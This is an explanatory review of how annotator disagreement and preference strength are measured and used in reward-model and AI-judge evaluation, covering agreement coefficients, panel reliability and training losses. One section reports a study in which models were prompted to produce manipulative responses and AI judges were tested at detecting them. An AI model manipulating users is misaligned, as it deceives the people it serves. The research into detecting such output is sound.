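A reward model should be less confident about pairs on which annotators disagree than about pairs on which they agree, whatever the cause of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this holds for models based on Llama 3 8B, some trained on one combined label per pair and others on every annotator's label. They examined the models' scores on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

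They found that the models separated diverging pairs about as decisively as agreed ones. For a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined numerical ratings, the average gap between the two responses was 1.57 points on agreed pairs and 1.22 on diverging ones. That is a noticeable reduction, though the gap was smaller still, at 0.86, on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. When annotators had significant preferences on both sides, the gap was 1.34, larger than for diverging pairs in general.

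The researchers also measured how well a small gap identifies pairs with significant preferences on both sides. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and training on every annotator's label did not solve the problem.

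A single score per response cannot represent this kind of conflict, because equal scores fit an even split between strong preferences just as well as general indifference. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a distribution of rewards. In one version, each response has a mean reward and a variance, and the difference between the two rewards determines the label. A difference within 0.5 of zero is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference.

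Suppose the difference has an average of zero. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts a tie 68% of the time and almost no significant preferences. If its standard deviation is 2, the model predicts a tie 20% of the time and a significant preference 23% of the time on each side (author's own calculation). A Bradley-Terry model would assign a probability of 0.5 in both cases.

These distributional models picked the preferred response about as accurately as the standard ones and raised AUROC by 0.16, to somewhere between 0.60 and 0.65. This is useful but still leaves many contested pairs undetected. The 2026 diffusion model, which also predicts a distribution, has a similar limitation. It produced separate clusters of scores for 63% of the responses that people had rated both low and high for helpfulness, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by no more than a point.

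Strength labels probably contributed to the improvement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that knowing only which response each annotator preferred cannot determine both the mean and the variance, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A mean-and-variance model that Fang, Han and colleagues trained for that paper on MultiPref, without strength labels, performed about as well as Bradley-Terry on standard benchmarks. The fixed cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 give Zhang and colleagues' model a scale, so it can use the difference between a slight and a significant preference. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it also outperformed an earlier mean-and-variance method that ignored both strength and ties.

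AI judges, which developers use to compare models, were no better at recognising when annotators disagreed. On MultiPref, a judge declared a winner in 73.8% of the pairs where annotators diverged and 73.1% of those where they agreed. Zhang and colleagues also used one of their distributional models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, and read them. For 21 of these prompts, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always favoured compliance. For six of the underspecified prompts, a model asked the user for clarification, and the judge preferred another response in five of those cases.

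## Choosing or ranking among more than two responses

When annotators pick the best of several responses, the labels alone don't show which disagreements are small, because the letters A to D only record where each response appeared on the screen. Partial credit for picks therefore requires someone to define a distance between responses. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), a study of graph annotation, notes that Krippendorff's alpha works with any distance. The researchers had to write their own distance for nodes, edges and whole graphs, because no public software had one.

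### One pick among four

The largest public example is Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). In each comparison, the annotator picked one of four responses. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure how much people disagree about the same responses.

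Neither the paper's main text nor its account of the data collection reports an agreement coefficient. The researchers wanted to record differences of opinion and told annotators to rely only on their own preferences. To catch careless work, which an agreement coefficient cannot distinguish from differences in taste, they used attention tests in which only one response fitted the prompt. In one test, a user asked for an essay for a science project, and the wrong responses were about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more tests.

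Exact-match kappa would probably be low on such data. If the four responses appear in random order, two annotators match by chance on 25% of prompts. Suppose that on every prompt, seven of ten annotators pick one response and the other three responses get one vote each. Two annotators then match 47% of the time, and kappa is only 0.29. If the ten split four, three, two and one, two annotators match 22% of the time, slightly less than chance (author's own calculation).

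Partial credit is hard to justify here if the labels are for training. A developer can turn one pick from four responses into three comparisons, in which the chosen response beats each of the others. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this in their experiments with direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Two annotators who pick different responses contradict each other on only one comparison, the one between their two picks. Every mismatch is therefore equally harmful, so an exact-match coefficient is appropriate.

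The argument for a full penalty is weaker when the responses are nearly identical. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four independent GPT-4o responses to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", all four began "Of course!" and went on to ask what was on the user's mind. Two annotators who pick different responses from that set hardly disagree. When the researchers told the model to write four responses together and represent diverse values, one response praised slowing down and another suggested spending five minutes on the task. A choice between those two reveals a difference in taste. Community Alignment mostly uses responses written together, so a full penalty for a mismatch is easier to defend there than in a dataset of near-duplicates.

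### Borrowing a distance from a value scale

The same paper contains a coding scheme that could be used to define a distance. Before building the dataset, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 in each country. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, each with a default response from Llama 3.3 70B and three curated ones. For most prompts, the curated responses varied along one of two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel had found in the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression values.

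Zhang, Milli and colleagues coded a traditional response as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular-rational one as 1, and did the same for survival and self-expression. They placed each participant on each dimension by averaging the codes of the responses that person chose. The codes could also be used to measure agreement, though the researchers did not do this. A traditional pick would be 0.5 away from a balanced pick and 1 away from a secular-rational one.

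A distance of this kind assumes that people chose on the basis of values. Suppose two participants choose each of the three curated responses equally often and match on half the prompts. Their picks are split between traditional and balanced on 20% of prompts, between balanced and secular-rational on another 20%, and between traditional and secular-rational on 10%. Exact-match kappa is 0.25, and quadratic kappa with the value codes is 0.40. Now suppose that both participants chose by length, and that the traditional response was always the shortest, the secular-rational one in the middle and the balanced one the longest. Quadratic kappa with distances based on length is 0.18 (author's own calculation). For the same picks, partial credit therefore raises kappa if the participants are assumed to have chosen by values and lowers it if they are assumed to have chosen by length. Zhang, Milli and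 colleagues acknowledge that participants may have judged the responses on considerations other than the chosen values.

Using the codes also means assuming that the balanced response lies exactly halfway between the other two, and the default response has no obvious code. The researchers excluded it from their main analysis, although participants picked it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. If two Americans each independently picked the default 61% of the time, both would pick a curated response on only 15% of prompts, and an agreement coefficient based on the codes would have to exclude the other 85%.

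In a supplementary analysis, the researchers included the default response, which was generally coded as secular-rational or self-expressive. If these codes were used to measure agreement, the default would be at a distance of zero from the curated response with the same code. A person who picked the default and a person who picked that curated response would then count as agreeing completely, even though their labels contradict each other in training.

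The 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment with ten or more annotators have no such codes. A developer could have an AI judge assign them, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues did for the responses of 21 language models. When comparing two of the curated responses, their judge correctly identified the one that better fitted a given value 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. The judge's mistakes would cause errors in the distance and therefore in the coefficient.

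### When both ends of the scale are failures

Distance weights can be unsuitable even for labels with an obvious order. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had five experts judge 30 answers from ChatInvent, an AI assistant at the drug company AstraZeneca. The options for completeness were "not complete", "partially complete" and "complete", which form a quality scale. The options for whether the assistant kept to its intended scope were "below target", "on target" and "above target".

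"Below target" and "above target" are at opposite ends of the list, but both mean that the assistant failed. If one expert chooses "below target" and another chooses "above target", they agree that the answer was unacceptable. An expert who chooses "on target" disagrees with both, but a distance-weighted coefficient treats that label as close to each of theirs. Granqvist and colleagues say that an ordinally weighted kappa is "not strictly appropriate" for this question and report it only for completeness. In a later analysis, they merged the two failure labels.

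The choice can change the conclusion completely. Suppose two experts judge 100 answers with these results:

| Labels from the two experts | Answers |
|---|---|
| Both "on target" | 50 |
| Both "below target" | 10 |
| Both "above target" | 10 |
| One "below target", one "above target" | 20 |
| One "on target", one "below target" | 5 |
| One "on target", one "above target" | 5 |

If the two experts use each label equally often, exact-match kappa is 0.50. Quadratic kappa is 0.00, because the 20 disagreements between opposite failures are each penalized four times as heavily as a near miss. If the two failure labels are merged, kappa is 0.80 (author's own calculation). The experts agree well on whether an answer is acceptable, but quadratic kappa does not show this.

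If the labels were "A is better", "tie" and "B is better", the zero would be informative, as it would be for Warrens's table of 30 items. The formula and the counts are the same either way, so the right weights depend only on what the labels mean.

In the actual study, agreement was lower on scope than on the other three criteria, whatever the weights. Granqvist and colleagues attribute this mainly to the five experts reading the instructions differently, since the number of answers each expert marked "below target" ranged from 1 to 13 out of 30.

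### Comparing two rankings

A ranking contains more information than a choice of the best response. Suppose one annotator ranks four responses ABCD, from best to worst, and another ranks them BACD. They disagree about which response is best but agree that C is third and D is last.

Treating each response's position as a label gives four pairs of labels, two of which match. Two random rankings match on a quarter of positions on average, so exact-match kappa is (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.33.

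Kendall's tau compares how two rankings order each pair of responses. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. If two rankings of four responses differ only in the order of A and B, five of the six pairs are in the same order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

Quadratic kappa squares the difference between each response's two positions. The squares are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Two positions drawn at random have an average squared difference of 2.5, so quadratic kappa is 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.80.

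For complete rankings without ties, quadratic kappa is the same as Spearman's rank correlation. Let d be the difference between the two positions of a response, and n the number of responses. Each annotator uses every position from 1 to n exactly once, so

Dₒ = Σd² / n and Dₑ = (n² − 1) / 6

Dividing one by the other gives

1 − Dₒ/Dₑ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

which is Spearman's formula. Ordinal alpha gives nearly the same result. Its distance normally depends on how often annotators use each label, but in complete rankings they use every position equally often, so the distance is simply proportional to the difference in position.

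The table compares ABCD with four other rankings (author's own calculation).

| Second ranking | Same first choice? | Exact-match kappa | Kendall's tau | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACD | No | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| ABDC | Yes | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| BADC | No | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ADCB | Yes | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

All three coefficients treat a swap at the top of the ranking the same as a swap at the bottom. Tau and quadratic kappa also score BADC well above ADCB, although only the annotator who gave ADCB agrees that A is best. A developer who trains only on the top response would want ADCB to score higher.

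Tau suits a reward model trained on all six comparisons from a ranking, because it falls by the same amount for each comparison on which the annotators disagree. It is equivalent to direction-only kappa. In the first row, the annotators choose the same side on five of the six comparisons, and chance agreement would be three, so direction-only kappa is (5/6 − 1/2) / (1/2) = 0.67, the same as tau. Quadratic kappa is higher because it gives more credit for small shifts in position, but that extra credit isn't useful for a Bradley-Terry model.

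Like direction-only kappa, all of these coefficients ignore strength of preference, so they treat a swap of A and B the same whether it reflects a trivial difference or a serious conflict.

### Kendall's W for larger panels

Kendall's W summarises the agreement of a whole panel in one figure. It starts by adding up the positions that the annotators gave to each response. If everyone agrees, the totals are far apart. If opinions cancel out, the totals are similar. With m annotators and n responses,

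W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when all the totals are equal.

Suppose five annotators rank four responses ABCD and five rank them BACD. The rank totals are 15 for A, 15 for B, 30 for C and 40 for D, with an average of 25. The squared deviations from that average sum to S = 100 + 100 + 25 + 225 = 450, which gives W = 0.90. A reader would take this for near-perfect agreement, although the panel is evenly split over which response is best. W would also be 0.90 if everyone ranked A first and B second and the panel split evenly over the order of C and D.

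The split over A and B matters more for training than the agreement about C and D. A reward model can learn from these rankings that C and D are worse, but not which of A and B is better. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, which are more likely to resemble A and B than C and D. The high W comes partly from agreement about responses that the trained model should rarely produce.

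W also has no correction for chance. For m annotators, the average Spearman correlation between pairs is r = (mW − 1) / (m − 1). Random rankings have an average correlation of zero, so their average W is 1/m, which is 0.50 for two annotators and 0.10 for ten. The two annotators who ranked ABCD and BACD have the same W as the panel of ten, 0.90, but their correlation is 0.80, while the panel's average correlation is 0.89. Researchers should therefore not compare W between panels of different sizes.

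### Rankings of manipulative responses

*But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement on both single choices and the ranking they imply. The study tested whether AI judges detect manipulation better when they can compare a response with a more honest alternative. The researchers produced the alternative with a steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activations that pushes its output towards honesty.

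They first had people check their data. For each of 130 questions, three annotators saw a response to an ordinary prompt, a response to a prompt that told the model to manipulate (the provoked response), and a steered version of the provoked response. The annotators chose the most and the least manipulative of the three responses, which gives a full ranking.

Krippendorff's alpha was between −0.03 and 0.04 for the single choices and 0.20 for the ranking, or 0.23 after the researchers dropped four of the 13 categories of manipulation as ambiguous. They attribute the near-zero values mostly to skewed labels, the problem that led Gwet to design his own coefficients. Annotators rated the provoked response as more manipulative than the ordinary one 72% of the time. Two people labelling independently at that rate would agree on 60% of questions, and the annotators agreed on 59%.

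The same skew can explain most of the higher alpha for the ranking. A single-choice label records which type of response the annotator chose. If all annotators tend to choose the provoked type, chance agreement rises and alpha gives no credit for their shared preference. A ranking gives each response a position, and all positions are equally common, so alpha counts the shared preference as agreement.

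Eshuijs and colleagues report that annotators ranked the provoked response above the ordinary one 77% of the time in the nine categories they kept. If annotators had ranked it above each of the other responses at that rate, with no further agreement about particular questions, ordinal alpha would be about 0.22, compared with the reported 0.23. For all 13 categories, a rate of 72% would give 0.15, compared with the reported 0.20 (author's own calculation, assuming that alpha treats each response as a separate item).

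Partial credit, given through the distance weights, accounts for only about half of the rise in alpha from zero to 0.22. The other half comes from the change in what counts as an item. Under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings, annotators with the 77% tendency would reach an exact-match alpha of about 0.11 on the same positions.

The shared tendency is still useful for training, because a reward model could learn from it that the provoked type of response is worse. In that respect, the near-zero alpha understates the labels' usefulness. But the ranking's alpha of 0.23 is little evidence that annotators agree on which questions produced unusually manipulative responses. Eshuijs and colleagues likewise rely on the overall tendency rather than on consensus about single questions. They did find a weak signal for single questions, since the annotators' majority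 vote matched an AI judge on 84% of questions without a tie, compared with the 77% expected by chance.

### Rankings of counselling dialogues

Agreement was much higher in a study of synthetic counselling sessions. In *Graph2Counsel*, Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues (2026) matched 100 of their AI-generated dialogues with dialogues about similar problems from three earlier datasets, CACTUS, MAGneT and SQPsychConv. Two clinicians from a group of four, all co-authors of the paper, ranked each set of four dialogues. Ordinal alpha was between 0.65 and 0.74 on the four criteria, which the researchers describe as substantial agreement.

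Most of that agreement is about one dataset, MAGneT. Its average rank was between 3.97 and 3.99 on every criterion, so the clinicians nearly always put it last of the four. Its dialogues were also the most repetitive in meaning, and Mandal and colleagues suggest that the text is templated. If two clinicians always put MAGneT last and ordered the other three at random, alpha would still be 0.60.

| Criterion | Reported alpha | Alpha implied by average ranks alone | Implied alpha without MAGneT |
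|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Counsellor competence | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Authenticity | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Conversational flow | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The last two columns are the author's own calculations. The first assumes that the clinicians agreed only on each dataset's general quality, not on the merits of particular dialogues. This assumption alone nearly reproduces the reported figures for authenticity and flow. The second treats MAGneT as always last and estimates the agreement on the order of the other three datasets. These estimates range from 0.13 to 0.34, compared with 0.20 in the manipulation study. The large difference between the two studies therefore comes mostly from including one dataset that was easy to recognise as the worst, and is little evidence that clinicians rank more consistently than the crowdworkers who judged manipulation.

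Mandal and colleagues wanted to know which dataset was best, so the agreement that mattered to them was about whole datasets. A reward model trained on the same rankings would learn mainly to avoid dialogues like MAGneT's. It would get much less consistent guidance on choosing between two good dialogues, which is the harder task for a developer whose model already writes competently.

Rankings also remove differences in how strictly people judge. If one person scores three systems 5, 4 and 3 and another scores them 4, 3 and 2, their scores differ for every system, but their rankings are identical. In *PsyEvo* (2026), three people scored counselling responses in 25 cases instead of ranking them, and ordinal alpha was only 0.04 to 0.35 on the six criteria. *PsyEvo* notes that low agreement on scores does not by itself show whether the raters order the systems consistently.

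## Graded scores against picks, and one annotator against a panel

People who disagree about scores may still agree about which option is better. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement for the same annotators in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026). The researchers, at the AI company Cohere, were testing a new way to evaluate rerankers, models that reorder search results to put the most relevant documents first. The annotators graded search documents rather than AI responses, so their grades are not preference labels in the usual sense.

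The 46 annotators were paid contractors, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject they graded. Three of them reviewed each of 311 contests, in which two rerankers each chose five documents for the same query. The annotators saw all the documents in random order, without knowing which reranker had chosen them. They answered four questions about each document, from whether it was on topic to whether it fully resolved the query. The most demanding question they answered "yes" to determined the document's grade, from 0 to 4.

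The researchers used each annotator's grades to work out which list that person would pick as better, rather than asking directly. The score they used gives more weight to documents near the top of a list.

| Label | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's grade | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.571 |
| One annotator's grade | Gwet's AC2, quadratic weights | 0.630 |
| One annotator's grade | Agreement within one step | 77.8% |
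| One annotator's pick | Percent agreement | 72.1% |
| One annotator's pick | Fleiss' kappa | 0.421 |
| Mean grade of a panel | Intraclass correlation | 0.802 |

The alpha in the table uses interval distances, so a disagreement between 0 and 1 counts as much as one between 3 and 4. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer review, uses ordinal alpha. Interval distances are reasonable for the Cohere grades because, when the researchers converted grades into list scores, the four steps between grades were worth roughly equal amounts (0.25, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30).

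### Why the gap between grades and picks is not partial credit

The 0.15 difference between 0.421 and 0.571 does not measure the effect of partial credit, because one figure is for agreement on how relevant a single document is and the other is for agreement on which of two lists is better. A strict annotator and a lenient one could differ by a point on every document and still favour the same list. Two others could agree on all but one document and favour opposite lists because of it.

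The items differ too. The researchers chose 221 of the 311 contests because two automatic metrics favoured different lists, which probably made the picks harder than usual. But each pick combines about eight grades, which averages out some of the noise.

Kappa would be lower for picks even if the annotators agreed equally well on both questions, because a pick between two options doesn't record how strongly the annotator preferred one. If annotators' underlying preferences between lists were normally distributed, a kappa of 0.421 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.61 (author's own calculation). By that measure, they agreed about lists at least as well as about documents.

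Changing the correction for chance can also produce very different agreement scores, even without partial credit. Annotators said a document fully resolved the query only 11.8% of the time. On these yes-or-no answers, Fleiss' kappa is 0.411 and Gwet's AC1 is 0.846, although both correspond to the same raw agreement of about 88% (author's own calculation).

To isolate the effect of partial credit, a researcher would have to compute exact-match alpha on the same grades. This is possible because Schmidt and colleagues released all 7,080 grades.

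### Panel reliability

An alpha of 0.571 is below even Krippendorff's threshold for tentative conclusions. But Schmidt and colleagues label each document with the mean of at least three grades, and a mean is more reproducible than a single grade. Panel reliability is how strongly those means should correlate with the means from a second, equally large panel of different annotators.

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts it from the reliability of one annotator. Suppose each label is the sum of a signal that annotators share, with variance S, and an individual error, with variance E. The reliability of a single label is the signal's share of the total variance:

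r = S / (S + E)

Averaging k labels leaves the signal unchanged. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the variance of the average error is E/k. The reliability of the average is therefore

r(k) = S / (S + E/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.571 and three annotators, this gives

3 × 0.571 / (1 + 2 × 0.571) = 1.713 / 2.142 = 0.80

The published 0.802 is almost identical to the formula's result. The formula works here because the researchers used interval alpha, which is nearly equal to the intraclass correlation for a single grade (0.572). It would not work with an exact-match alpha.

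Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the prediction by repeating a well-known annotation task twice. Each time, they collected 13 similarity ratings for each of 353 word pairs and limited how many ratings any one person could give. Alpha between the two repetitions was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13 ratings. The formula predicts 0.946 for the averages (author's own calculation).

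Wong and Paritosh say the formula probably also applies to quadratic kappa, because it is equivalent to an intraclass correlation. The table applies the formula to the preference datasets from earlier sections (author's own calculation).

| Dataset | One annotator | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere's search documents | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, before filtering | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
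| Birmingham study, rebuilt table | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| MultiPref | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Averaging and partial credit can both turn a low coefficient into a high one, but only averaging improves the data. Partial credit rescores the existing labels, so the choice of coefficient has no effect on a reward model trained on them. Averaging three labels adds evidence and cuts the error variance to a third, at three times the cost, but the training data benefits only if the developer trains on the average. If a developer collects three labels per pair for a small reliability check but only one for the rest of the data, the single-annotator figure is the one that describes the training set.

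Enough annotators can raise almost any starting reliability, so a high panel reliability is not evidence that the annotators agree with one another. If single labels had a reliability of only 0.10, a panel of 36 would reach 0.80. Wong and Paritosh therefore recommend reporting both single-label reliability, which describes the labelling process, and panel reliability, which describes the data people use. They leave open whether the usual thresholds should apply to panels.

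### Majority votes

The formula applies to averages, but developers often reduce a panel's preferences to a single winner. Wong and Paritosh know of no formula that predicts the reliability of a majority vote from the reliability of single labels. An example shows why the single-label figure is not enough to predict it.

Suppose two annotators pick the same response on 72.1% of pairs and choose A and B equally often, which gives a kappa of 0.44. This could happen if every pair were equally hard and each annotator picked the more popular response 83% of the time. The majority votes of two three-person panels would then match on 86% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.72. It could also happen if everyone agreed on 44% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. A majority of three random choices is still random, so the panels would match on only 72.1% of pairs, the same as single annotators (author's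 own calculation).

The share of annotators who prefer A has a panel reliability of 0.70 in both cases. A developer who trains on that share benefits from the extra annotators either way, but one who trains on the majority winner may not.

### When errors are not independent

Spearman-Brown counts anything annotators have in common as signal, including their shared mistakes. If they all favour longer text regardless of its content, a larger panel will reproduce that bias more reliably. The Cohere annotators favoured the longer list in 56.7% of contests, but length had no measurable effect on their picks once Schmidt and colleagues controlled for each list's scores on the two automatic metrics.

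Opposed tastes cause a different problem. Suppose annotators come equally from two groups, and 40% of the variance in their labels comes from shared judgments, 30% from a stable taste that is exactly opposite in the two groups, and 30% from noise.

| Comparison | Single annotators | Panels of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random from both groups | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Both from the same group | 0.70 | 0.96 |
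| One from each group | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The formula correctly predicts 0.87 for panels drawn at random, because each annotator's group is then random and opposite tastes tend to cancel. But the average is reproducible because it leaves out each annotator's stable group preference and keeps only what the groups have in common. If a developer recruited each panel from a single group, the panels would look extremely reliable until someone compared the two groups (author's own calculation).

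Removing annotators one at a time does not reveal such a split. In the Cohere study, alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581 whichever annotator the researchers left out. This rules out one careless person as the main source of disagreement, but alpha would be just as stable if the panel contained two sizeable groups with opposite tastes. To detect a split, researchers would have to compare agreement within groups with agreement between groups.

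### The same ratings with and without partial credit

Two studies each score one set of labels both ways. They compare people with AI judges on ratings of single texts, so they don't measure agreement between people on preference labels.

Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, tested whether AI models could check summaries of employee survey comments. Human evaluators and five models rated 70 AI-written summaries on a three-point scale, according to whether each theme's name, description and quotation fitted together.

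| Model compared with people | Percent agreement | Nominal alpha | Ordinal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 79% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Titan Express | 78% | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 76% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Nova Pro | 76% | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Partial credit raised alpha for every model, from 0.35–0.42 to 0.49–0.60. The models' ratings were therefore closer to the human ratings than exact matches suggest.

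The table also appears to contain an error. With two raters, nominal alpha can be only slightly higher than Cohen's kappa, but Titan Express has a kappa of 0.35, well below its nominal alpha of 0.41. For Sonnet 3.5, kappa is 0.44 and nominal alpha is 0.35. The two models' nominal alphas may have been swapped. If so, partial credit added between 0.14 and 0.22 for each model, instead of between 0.08 and 0.25, and Titan Express no longer falls from second place to last when the distance changes.

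The gain also varied among the models. Alpha rose from 0.47 (nominal) to 0.71 (ordinal) between Nova Pro and Llama, but only from 0.35 to 0.41 between the two Claude models.

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to show where the gain comes from. The benchmark tests whether a model acts on needs that a user has implied but not stated, and an AI judge, GPT-5.4, marks each response as a fail, a partial pass or a pass. To check the judge, the researchers had 17 people rate a sample of responses using the same criteria. They then compared the majority human rating with the judge's on the 45 responses that had at least three human ratings.

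| Human majority | Judge: fail | Judge: partial | Judge: pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Partial | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Pass | 3 | 7 | 15 |

They agreed exactly on 64.4% of responses and within one step on 93.3%. Like soft agreement in the Birmingham study, the second figure must be corrected for chance, because independent ratings in these proportions would be within one step of each other 76% of the time. The corrected figure is 0.72 (author's own calculation).

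Kappa between the judge and the human majority was 0.45 for exact matches, 0.52 with linear weights and 0.59 with quadratic weights. In the Birmingham study, quadratic weights added less than 0.03. They added more for the judge because it and the human majority gave opposite verdicts at 28% of the chance rate, while the Birmingham students chose opposite responses at 60% of it. Near misses occurred at roughly 70% of the chance rate in both studies (author's own calculation).

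Harfi and colleagues also compared the judge with each of the 258 individual ratings, which lets readers see both the effect of partial credit and the effect of a panel.

| Human label compared with the judge | Exact-match kappa | Quadratic kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Majority of at least three | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Quadratic weights raise kappa for individual ratings by 0.16 without changing any labels. Taking a majority vote raises exact-match kappa by 0.11, but it does change the labels. A reader who saw only the lowest and highest figures, 0.34 and 0.59, could not tell how much of the difference came from better labels.

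The comparison is approximate, because the individual ratings include some responses with too few ratings for a majority. With only 45 responses, the 95% interval for the highest figure runs from 0.34 to 0.79. The researchers also excluded one person for agreeing too little with the judge, which slightly favours the judge. Including that person lowers quadratic kappa for individual ratings from 0.50 to 0.48.

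## Preference strength as a training signal for reward models

Partial credit changes only how researchers score a set of labels. Developers can also use preference strength in training by adding it to the loss, the quantity that training is designed to minimise. If doing so improves the reward model, agreement about strength is worth measuring; otherwise, a coefficient that gives credit for such agreement counts information the model cannot use.

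There are two reasons to expect preference strength to help train reward models. First, a plain Bradley-Terry model infers strength from how often people choose each response, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) objects that equal frequencies can hide very different stakes. For example, the preference may be unanimous whether the worse answer contains a typing error or a fatal dose. Most datasets also contain only one comparison per pair, so there are no frequencies to observe. Second, according to *ResponseRank*, strength provides information about pairs nobody compared. A person who strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B probably prefers B to C.

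### Three losses

Let Δ be the reward model's score for the response the annotator preferred, minus its score for the other response. Let m be the strength of the preference, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). The three losses are

Plain Bradley-Terry: −ln σ(Δ)

Margin: −ln σ(Δ − m)

Scaled: −m ln σ(Δ)

Touvron and colleagues introduced the margin for Llama 2 so that the reward model would score clearly different responses further apart. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced in HelpSteer2-Preference, has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times.

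The table gives the loss and its slope (author's own calculation) when the model already scores the preferred response one point higher (Δ = 1). The slope measures how strongly training pushes the two scores apart.

| Loss function | Loss, strength 1 | Loss, strength 3 | Slope, strength 1 | Slope, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Margin | 0.69 | 2.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
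| Scaled | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.81 |

At this gap, the margin and scaled losses treat a strong preference similarly, but they differ once the model has learned the pair. At Δ = 4 and strength 3, the margin loss has a slope of 0.27 and the scaled loss has a slope of 0.05. Using the margin loss means assuming that a strong preference should correspond to a wide gap in scores, while the scaled loss requires only the assumption that the pair should count more in training.

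The margin and scaled losses also change what happens when annotators conflict. Suppose one says that A is much better and another says that B is slightly better. The plain loss is lowest when A and B have equal scores. The margin loss is lowest when A scores 1 point higher, and the scaled loss when A scores ln 3, or about 1.10 points, higher. If both preferences are strong, all three losses are lowest at equal scores. Under the margin and scaled losses, a slight reversal therefore offsets less of a strong preference than a strong reversal does. Distance-weighted coefficients likewise treat slight reversals as less serious. Under all three losses, two labels that favour the same response move the scores in the same direction, however much they differ in strength.

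### The 2024 comparison on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues trained reward models with all three losses on the same 6,766 pairs, starting from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. They trained a second set starting from a regression model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The scores are percentages on RewardBench.

| Loss | From scratch | Started from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
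| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Scaling added 1.2 and 1.0 points, and the margin added nothing and 0.3. These differences are small for a benchmark of RewardBench's size. With 2,985 tasks, a score near 92% has a 95% interval of about one point either way, before accounting for the equal weight given to four categories of unequal size (author's own calculation). Comparing two models on the same tasks can be more precise, but the table has only one score per loss and no repeated training runs. When training from scratch, scaling also had uneven effects across categories. It raised the score on difficult chat comparisons from 80.3 to 83.5 and on safety from 90.5 to 93.2, but lowered it on reasoning from 97.9 to 96.0.

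Starting from the regression model helped about as much as scaling the loss did. The regression model scored 93.0 by itself, and only the scaled loss improved on that. It had been trained on graded ratings, and the differences between those ratings correlate at 0.90 with the preference labels. The "plain" model in the second column had therefore already learned much about preference strength from those ratings. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether the training makes full use of it.

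The training pairs had passed NVIDIA's filter, so the retained annotators agreed on which response was better in every pair. The experiment therefore cannot show whether preference strength helps to resolve conflicts between annotators, the case in which the loss functions differ most.

Wang and colleagues also adapted the three losses to train language models with direct preference optimization (DPO), but the benefit did not clearly carry over. On Arena Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge, the resulting models scored 52.8 (plain), 52.6 (margin) and 52.9 (scaled), with intervals of nearly three points either way. These differences are too small to rank the losses, although Wang and colleagues read the results as support for modelling preference strength.

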